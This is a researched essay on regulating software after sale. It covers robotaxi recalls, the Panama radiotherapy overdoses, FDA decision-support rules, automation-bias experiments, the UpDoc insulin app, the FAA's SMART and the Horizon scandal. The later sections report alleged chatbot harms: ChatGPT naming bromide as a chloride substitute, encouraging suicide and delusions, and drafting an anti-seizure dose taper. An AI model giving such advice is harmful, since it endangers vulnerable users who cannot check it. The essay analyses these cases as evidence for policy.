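In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all of those it had sold in the United States. The recall concerned Autosteer, the part of Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system that steers within a lane while the driver supervises. NHTSA had been investigating since August 2021, after several Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles, and concluded that the system's controls might not keep drivers attentive enough. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but sent out a software update that made visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers switched Autosteer on, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay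 attention.

When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part. It also opened a recall query, because updated cars were still crashing. An update can reach two million cars within days, but it may not change how their owners drive. The agency noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

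### Waymo's school bus and freeway recalls

Waymo owns its robotaxis, so it can update or stop all of them without asking anyone. In December 2025 it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because a car could stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the fault to an August 2025 update that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo had already designed the cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Together, these features led some cars to calculate that they were in a school bus's way and move on to clear the road.

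The first known incident was on September 22. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company decided on October 30 to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. Every affected vehicle had the fix by November 17, about two weeks before Waymo decided to conduct a recall. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Waymo believed that its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo had said that updates had resolved the problem. The district had counted 19 in all and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were arriving at or leaving school. An NHTSA official noted this in an email and asked whether Waymo would agree (Topka,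 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). A year later, the agency opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

The same thing happened on freeways. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and on May 18 seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the new software recognized construction zones better and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. All the cars had the new software by June 29.

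Eleven more closed-lane incidents followed between October 1 and November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It did this by changing the company's permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, it was still working on a permanent remedy. The company reported no collisions or injuries in these closed-lane incidents.

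Waymo filed a second recall the same day, over how its cars respond to people directing traffic. One car had followed an officer's directions and was then in a collision after something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had already finished the update for this recall on November 6.

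### What Cruise left out

NHTSA is using a recall query to check whether Waymo's school bus fix worked. It has not found that Waymo misled it, but Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, did. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

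Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and in November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision. In September 2024, it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. Two months later, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

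The report left out the part of the crash that the software had caused. An investigator who knew only about the first impact could have blamed the hit-and-run driver and seen no defect to fix. Oversight after sale depends heavily on company reports, because the company holds the video and the data.

### Federal proposals in 2026

Several federal proposals would remove or rewrite equipment rules that assume a human driver. In June 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. An October proposal covers equipment, including cyan lights, for vehicles that only a computer can drive (Carter, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*).

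Rules on how such vehicles drive are at an earlier stage. The administration was developing some in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The Office of Management and Budget's federal regulatory agenda lists a plan for NHTSA to seek comments on how to assess automated driving. The agency expects to eventually identify driving skills that companies must demonstrate in objective, repeatable tests. For now, it often relies on persuasion. In the summer, the department urged developers to stop their cars from getting in the way of police, fire trucks and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

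### Speed against public exposure

The best argument for overseeing vehicle software after sale is that fixes can reach the road sooner. Waymo updated its whole fleet 18 days after deciding to fix the school bus fault, whereas the 737 MAX stayed grounded for 20 months. If an agency had to approve every release, cars with known faults might stay on the road while the fix waited for review. Delay also does harm if the cars are safer than human drivers. Rivers reports that Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but a good average can obscure a specific weakness, such as how the cars behave around school buses.

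However, the children on those buses and the workers in the construction zones never agreed to take part in a test. Waymo learned from dozens of incidents that hurt nobody, but Cruise's fault in San Francisco came to light because it had injured someone. Quick updates also spread mistakes quickly, and one of them introduced the school bus fault. The same kinds of incident continued after both the school bus and the freeway recalls, so the remedies were in effect tested on the public too.

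Approval before sale would not necessarily have prevented this. An examiner in August 2025 would have had to guess that changing how cars predict traffic would affect how they wait for buses. Regulators could instead require each new release to pass a fixed set of tests, including some with school buses and closed lanes, before it reaches the road. Companies could run most of these tests in simulation in a few days, so fixes would still go out quickly. The tests would cover only hazards that somebody had already thought of, so regulators would still need crash reports and the power to stop a fleet to deal with the others.

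## When a person stands between the software and the harm

The argument that advisory software is harmless depends on the person who acts on its output noticing when that output is wrong. In Panama in 2000 and 2001, trained hospital staff used wrong output from a planning program for months before anyone noticed.

### The Panama overexposures

The Instituto Oncológico Nacional, a cancer hospital in Panama, gave radiotherapy to about 1,100 people in 2000. Its treatment machine used radioactive cobalt, which emits radiation at a known rate, so the dose depended on how long the beam stayed on. A separate planning program, made by Multidata, calculated that time. A physicist copied the figure from a printout into the patient's chart, and a second physicist checked and signed it. Apart from its diagrams, the program was text-only software, because its results reached the machine only through people.

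*Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) presents the findings of a team of experts sent by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Hospitals often place blocks in a radiation beam to shield healthy tissue. The program that calculated treatment times could account for at most four blocks, but in August 2000 a doctor wanted to use five. The physicists found that they could get around the limit by tracing the outlines of several blocks together, as if they were one. The program accepted the outlines in several forms, and for at least one of them it returned about twice the correct treatment time. It gave no warning and drew the same diagram as it would have for a correct entry.

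The hospital used the new method on 28 patients with prostate or cervical cancer before staff discovered the error in March 2001. By the time the IAEA's team arrived in late May, eight had died, at least five of them probably from the radiation. The team expected about three-quarters of the 20 survivors to develop serious complications. *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama*, which describes the work of physicists from the Pan American Health Organization, reports that 23 of the 28 had died by September 2005, at least 18 of them from the effects of radiation.

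The IAEA traced the cause to how staff entered data into the planning program. The machine that delivered the radiation had worked properly throughout, so an inspector who examined only that machine would have found nothing wrong.

Two physicists signed each chart, but they checked only that the numbers had been copied correctly. Nobody recalculated the treatment time by hand. Even a rough calculation might have exposed the error, because blocks at the edge of a beam normally change the dose at its center only slightly. If a patient needs one minute of treatment without blocks and the printout gives two minutes with them, the printout is probably wrong.

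The patients' reactions offered another chance to catch the error. Some had early symptoms of overexposure, but staff did not realize how serious they were. Patients received treatment at one site and check-ups at another, so the feedback in the control loop came late and usually went to a doctor who had not prescribed the radiation.

The physicists used a method that the manual did not describe, and they did not test it first. But the IAEA also questioned whether the manual was clear enough, and it recommended that such programs warn users who depart from the instructions. A clearer manual and a warning would have made it easier for the physicists to do the checking that the design depended on.

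The accident disproves the claim that text-only software cannot hurt anyone. It is consistent with Ng and Howard's narrower position that software should be reviewed according to its use, because radiotherapy planning is plainly a medical use.

### Advice that US law exempts

In the United States, software that uses a patient's scans to plan radiotherapy is a medical device, even if a professional reviews every plan. Some other software that advises clinicians is exempt. Congress created the exemption in 2016, and the FDA explains how it interprets the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To be exempt, software must meet four criteria:

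1. **Inputs:** It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
2. **Medical information:** It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms, a single test result or a treatment guideline.
3. **Recommendations:** It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
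4. **Independent review:** It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

The independent-review criterion is based on the idea that a human reader makes advice safe. If a doctor can see why a program recommends a drug, the doctor can reject a bad recommendation, so the FDA does not need to examine the program first. The law treats readers as a safeguard only when they have what they need to check the advice.

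The FDA recommends that makers state which patients the software is for, what information it uses and how they developed and tested it. It also recommends that the software flag missing, corrupted or unexpected data. Panama's planning program would have fallen short of the second recommendation, because it accepted an unusual entry and drew a normal diagram.

The FDA gives the example of a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics, and doctors have plenty of time to consider the options. The FDA would still treat it as a device, because doctors cannot see which details of the patient's record it used or what most influenced the result. A program that lists treatments for kidney failure can be exempt if it identifies the guidelines it follows and shows how the patient matches them.

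The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so software that gives medical recommendations to patients or their caregivers still counts as a device. One of the FDA's examples is a calculator that tells people with diabetes how much insulin to take with a meal. It fails the recommendations criterion because its user is not a health professional, and the independent-review criterion because the decision is urgent. The ward program that displays "10 units" to a nurse would probably not qualify either, because it gives one specific dose for a decision that must be made soon.

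This approach has two weaknesses. First, the exemption depends on what the maker intends and what the clinician is able to review, not on what clinicians actually do. The physicists in Panama could have recalculated the treatment times but did not. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation in practice. Second, a maker can decide for itself that its product is exempt, so the FDA may never see a product that its maker wrongly judged exempt. The government can bring exempt software back under device law if it finds that serious harm is reasonably likely, but it must first notify the public and invite comments.

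### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued its first final guidance on these criteria in September 2022. It replaced that guidance on January 6, 2026, and issued a corrected version on January 29. Lawyers disagreed about whether the revision gave less weight to two of the agency's main concerns, automation bias and the lack of time to check advice when decisions are urgent.

JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* described the FDA as "walking back these factors" and so allowing more software to avoid device status. The law firm Cooley wrote in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the agency had moved its discussion of automation bias to a different criterion. Covington, another law firm, similarly wrote in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions had not changed.

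The text of the guidance supports Cooley and Covington. The FDA moved urgency and automation bias from its discussion of the recommendations criterion to its discussion of independent review. It now says that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the independent-review criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check it. Software must meet all four criteria to be exempt, so failing this one makes it a device.

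Part of the confusion came from the January 6 version, which still mentioned urgency under the recommendations criterion. The National Law Review suggested that this might be an oversight. The FDA deleted the wording on January 29 and called the change a minor correction. Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirmed in their March webinar slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that urgency still counts under independent review.

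The revision did relax one rule. The FDA holds that software giving a single specific answer, instead of a list of options, fails the recommendations criterion. But it now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may recommend a single antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms and recent treatment.

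Moving urgency to the independent review criterion limits this relaxation. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble can benefit from it, but one that estimates the risk over the next 24 hours cannot, because it also fails independent review. If urgency had counted only under the recommendations criterion, makers of software for urgent decisions could have argued that the new policy covered their products too.

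Covington notes that the FDA has not defined when a decision is time-critical, and the National Law Review points out that the agency has not explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. A program that wrongly presents one treatment as the only choice could therefore appear to qualify, and the doctor would see no alternatives on the screen to prompt a second thought.

### How often people follow wrong advice

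According to the FDA, automation bias can cause errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the software did not prompt them.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested how students in a simplified flight simulator responded to a computer aid that sometimes made mistakes. Half the students had the aid, which pointed out events on the instruments, and half did not. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though they knew their other instruments were always right.

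Experiments with doctors have also found substantial effects, though students may give in to a computer more easily than professionals do. The table compares four of the experiments with doctors. The third column gives accuracy without wrong advice, which means with no advice in the heart-tracing and lung studies and with correct advice in the other two.

| Experiment | Participants | Without wrong advice | With wrong advice |
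|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tracings (2003) | 30 hospital residents | 57% | 48% |
| Mammograms (2023) | 11 inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 20% |
| Mammograms (2023) | 5 very experienced radiologists | 82% | 46% |
| Lung problems (2023) | 457 hospital clinicians | 73% | 62% |
| Diagnosis with a chatbot (2025) | 44 physicians | 85% | 73% |

In the first experiment, *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti asked residents to read electrocardiograms with and without a computer's interpretation. When the computer was wrong, residents agreed with it 68% of the time if they could see its answer, and gave the same wrong answer 35% of the time if they could not. Some of the agreement therefore came from hard-to-read tracings, and only the difference of 33 percentage points can be attributed to the computer.

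In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues told radiologists that an AI system had suggested a category for each of 50 mammograms. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of them wrong. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Only five radiologists were in that group, so the exact figure is uncertain.

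The largest of the four experiments, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, also tested whether explanations protect people from bad advice. Clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and judged the likely causes. Advice from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3. For clinicians who also saw images highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model, the biased advice lowered accuracy by 9.1 points. The difference between 11.3 and 9.1 was small enough to be due to chance.

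This result raises doubts about the assumption behind the independent-review criterion, that clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation will notice when the recommendation is bad. It does not refute the assumption, because a highlighted X-ray gives a doctor much less to check than the guidelines and patient details the FDA recommends showing. But it suggests that makers should test their explanations on clinicians before relying on those explanations.

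*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues. The researchers gave six cases to physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on using AI, and let them consult a chatbot's recommendations if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those physicians scored 12 points lower on average than the others, so the training did not fully protect them.

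The evidence on urgency is less clear than the FDA's guidance implies. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 7% of cases, experts who had been right changed to a wrong answer after seeing the advice. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. This is one small study, and the FDA has a separate reason for its rule, which is that a doctor with no time to read an explanation cannot use it.

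None of these experiments counted injuries. The participants knew their mistakes would not harm patients, and the researchers supplied far more bad advice than a good product would. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled earlier studies and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about 26%, a smaller effect than in the mammogram study.

Correct advice also prevents errors. Based on the figures from Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians would do better with AI than without it as long as fewer than about one case in five came with biased advice. This estimate counts every mistake equally, though, and one missed heart attack may outweigh many small improvements.

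A person who reads the software's advice before acting on it catches some errors and misses others. How many they catch depends on their experience, the time they have and whether they can check the advice against anything else. A regulator could count the reader as one safeguard among several, but needs evidence of how well that reader performs with that product.

### Sorting text by directness and consequence

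Patients usually have fewer ways to check advice than clinicians do. In August 2026 the FDA asked for views on how to judge the risk of generative AI, including chatbots that patients use directly. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency had not previously set out a comprehensive approach to these products.

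The discussion paper grades each function of a product on two scales. The first is how independently the software acts. It runs from non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease, to information that directs an action, such as telling someone to seek emergency care, then to action under a clinician's supervision, and finally to fully autonomous action. The second scale is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the FDA's examples, which the table arranges by the two scales.

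| | Lower consequences | Higher consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives information** | Hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Whether to go to the emergency room with chest pain; how to adjust basal insulin |
| **Acts autonomously** | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

Basal insulin is the background dose that people with diabetes need between meals and overnight. A chatbot that recommends changing this dose outputs only text, as does one that recommends a cream for a rash. The first scale lowers the risk rating of text somewhat because a person has to act on it, as Ng and Howard would expect. The second scale prevents that reduction from making all text low-risk.

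The FDA suggests that advice to patients may rank higher on the consequences scale than the same advice to clinicians would, because patients often cannot check it. A doctor advised to double a patient's basal insulin can at least look at the patient's records.

The agency would also consider the text's practical effect. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive. Reviewers would consider whole conversations, since a chat can begin with general information and drift into instructions. They would also count excessive caution as a failure, because sending everyone to the emergency room causes harm.

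The FDA would have makers test these products somewhat as doctors are tested. A maker would first run the finished device through many simulated cases, which might check whether it recognizes emergencies, converts units correctly and stays within its purpose, and whether it encourages automation bias. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example with actors playing patients or by recording the device's answers without showing them to anyone providing care. Riskier functions would need more evidence, but not every product would need a clinical trial.

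*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* has no legal force. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in policy and does not address whether the agency has the legal power to adopt these ideas. Comments were due by October 19. In *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter expects the comments to influence what evidence the agency later requires and how it handles changes to these products.

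Much of the debate among device makers will probably be about timing. The FDA asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale if companies monitor their products closely afterward. Innolitics, which helps companies bring medical software to market, strongly supports the idea and said it would submit a comment. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, often months before launch, whereas monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. It also says the cost of studies can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything.

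Monitoring works best when failures are visible. Waymo had video of its cars passing school buses, but a chatbot's maker may never learn that a patient followed its advice at home and became ill. The FDA's options include having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations. They would find some bad advice without waiting for an injury report, but only after patients had read it.

### Does UpDoc use a language model?

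UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, may already be such a product. On June 25, 2026, its maker announced that the FDA had cleared the app, which the company calls the first software as a medical device to use patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). But a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized any device enabled by generative AI.

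The FDA cleared UpDoc on December 23, 2025, and its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists the device under number K253281 as a drug dose calculator. The agency's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a "Conversation Service" separate from the "Clinical Service", but neither this summary nor the clearance letter and company summary published with it mentions a language model. The claim that UpDoc uses one therefore rests on the company's own description.

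Both accounts may be true. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm determines the doses. The FDA may have regarded the dose calculator as the device and the conversation as a way to enter data, though this view does not appear in its records.

A doctor sets a treatment plan with starting and maximum doses, a target range for blood sugar and rules for adjusting the insulin. Patients can then report their readings, meals and symptoms to the app by typing, chatting or speaking. The app calculates the next dose from the doctor's rules and tells the patient. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

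This design limits the effect of a mistake in the conversation. Suppose a patient taking 20 units says their blood sugar is 130, but the app records 310. The algorithm might then raise the dose when it should have left it unchanged. But by default a single adjustment cannot exceed 20%, so the next dose would be at most 24 units, rather than the 200 that a misplaced decimal point could produce. Four such increases in a row would double the dose if the doctor's maximum allowed it.

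The app had no clinical testing, according to UpDoc's summary in the clearance file (FDA, 2025). The company supplied software tests, security tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. The FDA compared the app with d-Nav, an older insulin calculator that patients operate with a keypad. Recording a wrong number is the new risk that a language model would add, and the public records do not show how often the conversation service does so.

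The FDA also approved a change control plan for UpDoc. The plan allows the company to add languages, ways of entering data and dosing features, and to change the highest dose that doctors can set. The dosing logic must remain deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose. Imported data must match manually entered values exactly, and tests must find no unit conversion errors.

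In the UpDoc app that the FDA cleared, the chatbot does not choose the dose, so the clearance is weak evidence that the agency will accept a chatbot's medical judgment. It is better evidence that a company can give patients a conversational product and still keep the dangerous decision in a small piece of software that reviewers can check.

### SMART and the people who manage air traffic

The FAA has less public evidence for its own advisory tool, SMART, an AI system that helps staff manage the flow of aircraft across the United States. SMART combines 200 streams of data to recommend how to manage airspace and schedule flights, according to the FAA's announcement *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*. The agency says the tool does not feed air traffic control directly, so a person has to act on its advice before any aircraft changes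 course.

SMART, an AI tool for managing airspace, went into use in the Washington, DC, area on September 21, 2026. The FAA says it can "predict traffic flows and identify potential conflicts before they occur" (Graham, 2026, *DC-area airports first to deploy AI tool for airspace management*). Three weeks later, members of Congress asked the agency to pause the rollout, raising concerns about safety testing, controller training and oversight (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*).

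The FAA instead expanded the system, and by November 12 it covered all 22 en route centers, which direct aircraft between airports (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). On November 24, Ryan reported that House Democrats were asking for details of the safety testing, staff training and oversight.

The results published so far concern efficiency. The $875 million system had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel, according to Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026). That is three or four flights a day over about seven weeks in one region, too few to reveal a rare but dangerous error.

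The FAA's argument that people remain in charge is somewhat persuasive. Controllers still keep aircraft apart, and pilots have collision-avoidance equipment, so several safeguards would usually have to fail before a bad recommendation hurt anyone. A poor choice of route may waste only time and fuel.

Omission errors are a bigger concern because staff can examine a bad recommendation and reject it, but they have nothing to examine when a warning is missing. If they come to expect SMART to warn them of conflicts, they may also look less carefully when it gives no warning, as the students in the flight simulator did.

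The FAA's 2024 guidance tells aircraft manufacturers to verify their assumptions about pilots. It does not cover SMART, which runs on the ground. The FAA both uses SMART and is the safety regulator. It could answer much of the lawmakers' concern by publishing how often the tool's predictions are wrong, how often staff reject its recommendations, and how well staff notice conflicts in tests where the tool fails to flag them.

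## Injuries traced to text alone

Air traffic staff can check a bad recommendation from SMART with colleagues and against other equipment, but someone at home who asks a chatbot how much medicine to take often can't do either. Several kinds of evidence bear on whether text has injured such people, and they differ in what they can prove. A case report can establish that a person was hurt, but not how often this happens. A public inquiry can question witnesses and demand documents. A legal complaint contains only one side's allegations, which a court may not have tested. Randomized trials are the best way to show causation, but researchers cannot let volunteers come to harm, so they measure bad decisions instead of injuries.

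### Bromide in place of salt

A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbor was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) reports that he had bromide poisoning, which was common in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide.

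Once he had improved, the man said he had read about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride) but found advice only on cutting down sodium. He had studied nutrition in college, so he decided to experiment with cutting out chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. The bromide in his blood reached 1,700 milligrams per liter, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He spent three weeks in the hospital and was stable two weeks after he left.

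The hospital's first results were also misleading, because its chloride test counts bromide as chloride when bromide levels are high. The man therefore appeared to have too much chloride, which he had been avoiding. The doctors worked out the cause because they had other test results that did not fit the figure and help from poison control specialists, while the patient had nothing similar to check ChatGPT's answer against.

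The blood test is strong evidence that bromide made the man ill, but the evidence about ChatGPT is weaker. The doctors never saw the conversation, in which the man said he read that bromide can replace chloride. They think this was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The answer also included a note that context matters, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

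This test makes the man's account plausible, but it does not show that he would have kept eating salt without a chatbot, since the experiment was his own idea. The chatbot's answer may have been chemically correct and dangerous only because he was asking about food. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that when the case first appeared, OpenAI said it was working to reduce such risks and to train its products to prompt people to seek professional advice.

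### Shortfalls that did not exist

Horizon is an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the UK Post Office, which began installing it in 1999. The postmasters who ran local branches entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much money each branch should have. In December 2019, the High Court in London confirmed that errors in the software could cause it to show shortfalls that did not exist.

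The Post Office treated the figures as reliable, made postmasters pay for the supposed losses, and prosecuted many of them for offenses such as theft and false accounting. Courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. About 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Journal's *Dozens of people affected by UK post office scandal contemplated suicide*.

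A public inquiry led by Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It reported that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and blamed Horizon or the Post Office for this, and that ten of them had attempted it. The inquiry also considered the deaths of 13 people, six of them former postmasters, whose families said they had taken their own lives because Horizon showed a false shortfall.

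Williams wrote that he could not make "a definitive finding that there is a causal connection" between Horizon and all 13 deaths, but he did not rule it out "as a real possibility". A headline on the blog Post Office Scandal called the 13 suicides "directly linked" to the scandal, which is a stronger claim than Williams made. According to the blog, the figure came from the Post Office, after the inquiry asked how many such deaths it knew of. Williams noted that there might be other, unreported deaths.

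The case of Martin Griffiths, a postmaster in Cheshire, shows why the judge was cautious. His accounts began to show false shortfalls in 2009, and he spent four years asking the computer helpdesk for assistance without success. In May 2013 he was injured in a robbery at his branch, and a Post Office investigator advised that he was partly to blame for the loss. In July the Post Office gave him notice that it would end his contract. He died by suicide that autumn, aged 59. Nobody can separate the effect of the false figures from that of the robbery and the way the Post Office treated him.

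The evidence for other harms is firmer. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report* lists bankruptcies, lost homes, broken marriages and long prison sentences, and mentions reports that some people became ill. Sir Wyn Williams accepts that individual stories may contain inaccuracies, because people were recalling events from many years earlier, but is satisfied that they show the type of harm people suffered. By mid-2025 the courts had quashed the convictions of 111 people, and a law passed in 2024 had quashed hundreds more.

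Horizon had no link to equipment and did not use AI. Its figures did harm because an institution acted on them, and people there made the harm worse instead of catching the error. Auditors, investigators, lawyers and judges all saw the figures, so the number of people who read an output is a poor predictor of whether anyone will question it.

### What plaintiffs allege about chatbots

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Raine had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both descriptions of the chats could be accurate, since months of conversation can contain harmful replies as well as many referrals to help.

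Many more lawsuits followed. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in a US court, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed on October 13 and 14 alone. Eight came from state attorneys general, who accuse OpenAI of falsely telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe. They allege, for example, that the products encouraged suicide, violence and delusions, and gave dangerous medical advice. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, so courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims.

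The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four of the other October complaints in San Francisco on behalf of people allegedly harmed by OpenAI's products. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). The group had already filed a dozen cases. California has combined many of the earlier cases in a coordinated proceeding, which lets one judge decide questions they share, and the group expects the new cases to join it.

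Another October suit comes closest to the insulin example because it is about a dose. The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. To show that the text caused her death, they would have to prove what ChatGPT wrote, that she followed it, and that the lower dose killed her. The last may be the hardest to prove, because epilepsy sometimes kills people who take their medicine as prescribed.

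The person harmed may be someone other than the reader. The estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced the son's delusions about her.

These are allegations, and the number of lawsuits does not show how often chatbots cause deaths. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them will die by suicide whatever a chatbot writes. Because the group is so large, even a small effect of the chatbot's replies, good or bad, could change the outcome for many people. Measuring that effect would require comparing similar people who did and did not use a chatbot, whereas a lawsuit examines one person. But lawyers can often obtain the full conversation, which the doctors in the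 bromide case could not.

### When the public asks a chatbot for medical help

The largest test of how well people use chatbots for medical decisions involved 1,298 adults in the UK. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave each participant descriptions of an imaginary illness and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying home to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches and their own knowledge.

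| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as the participants with a chatbot, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

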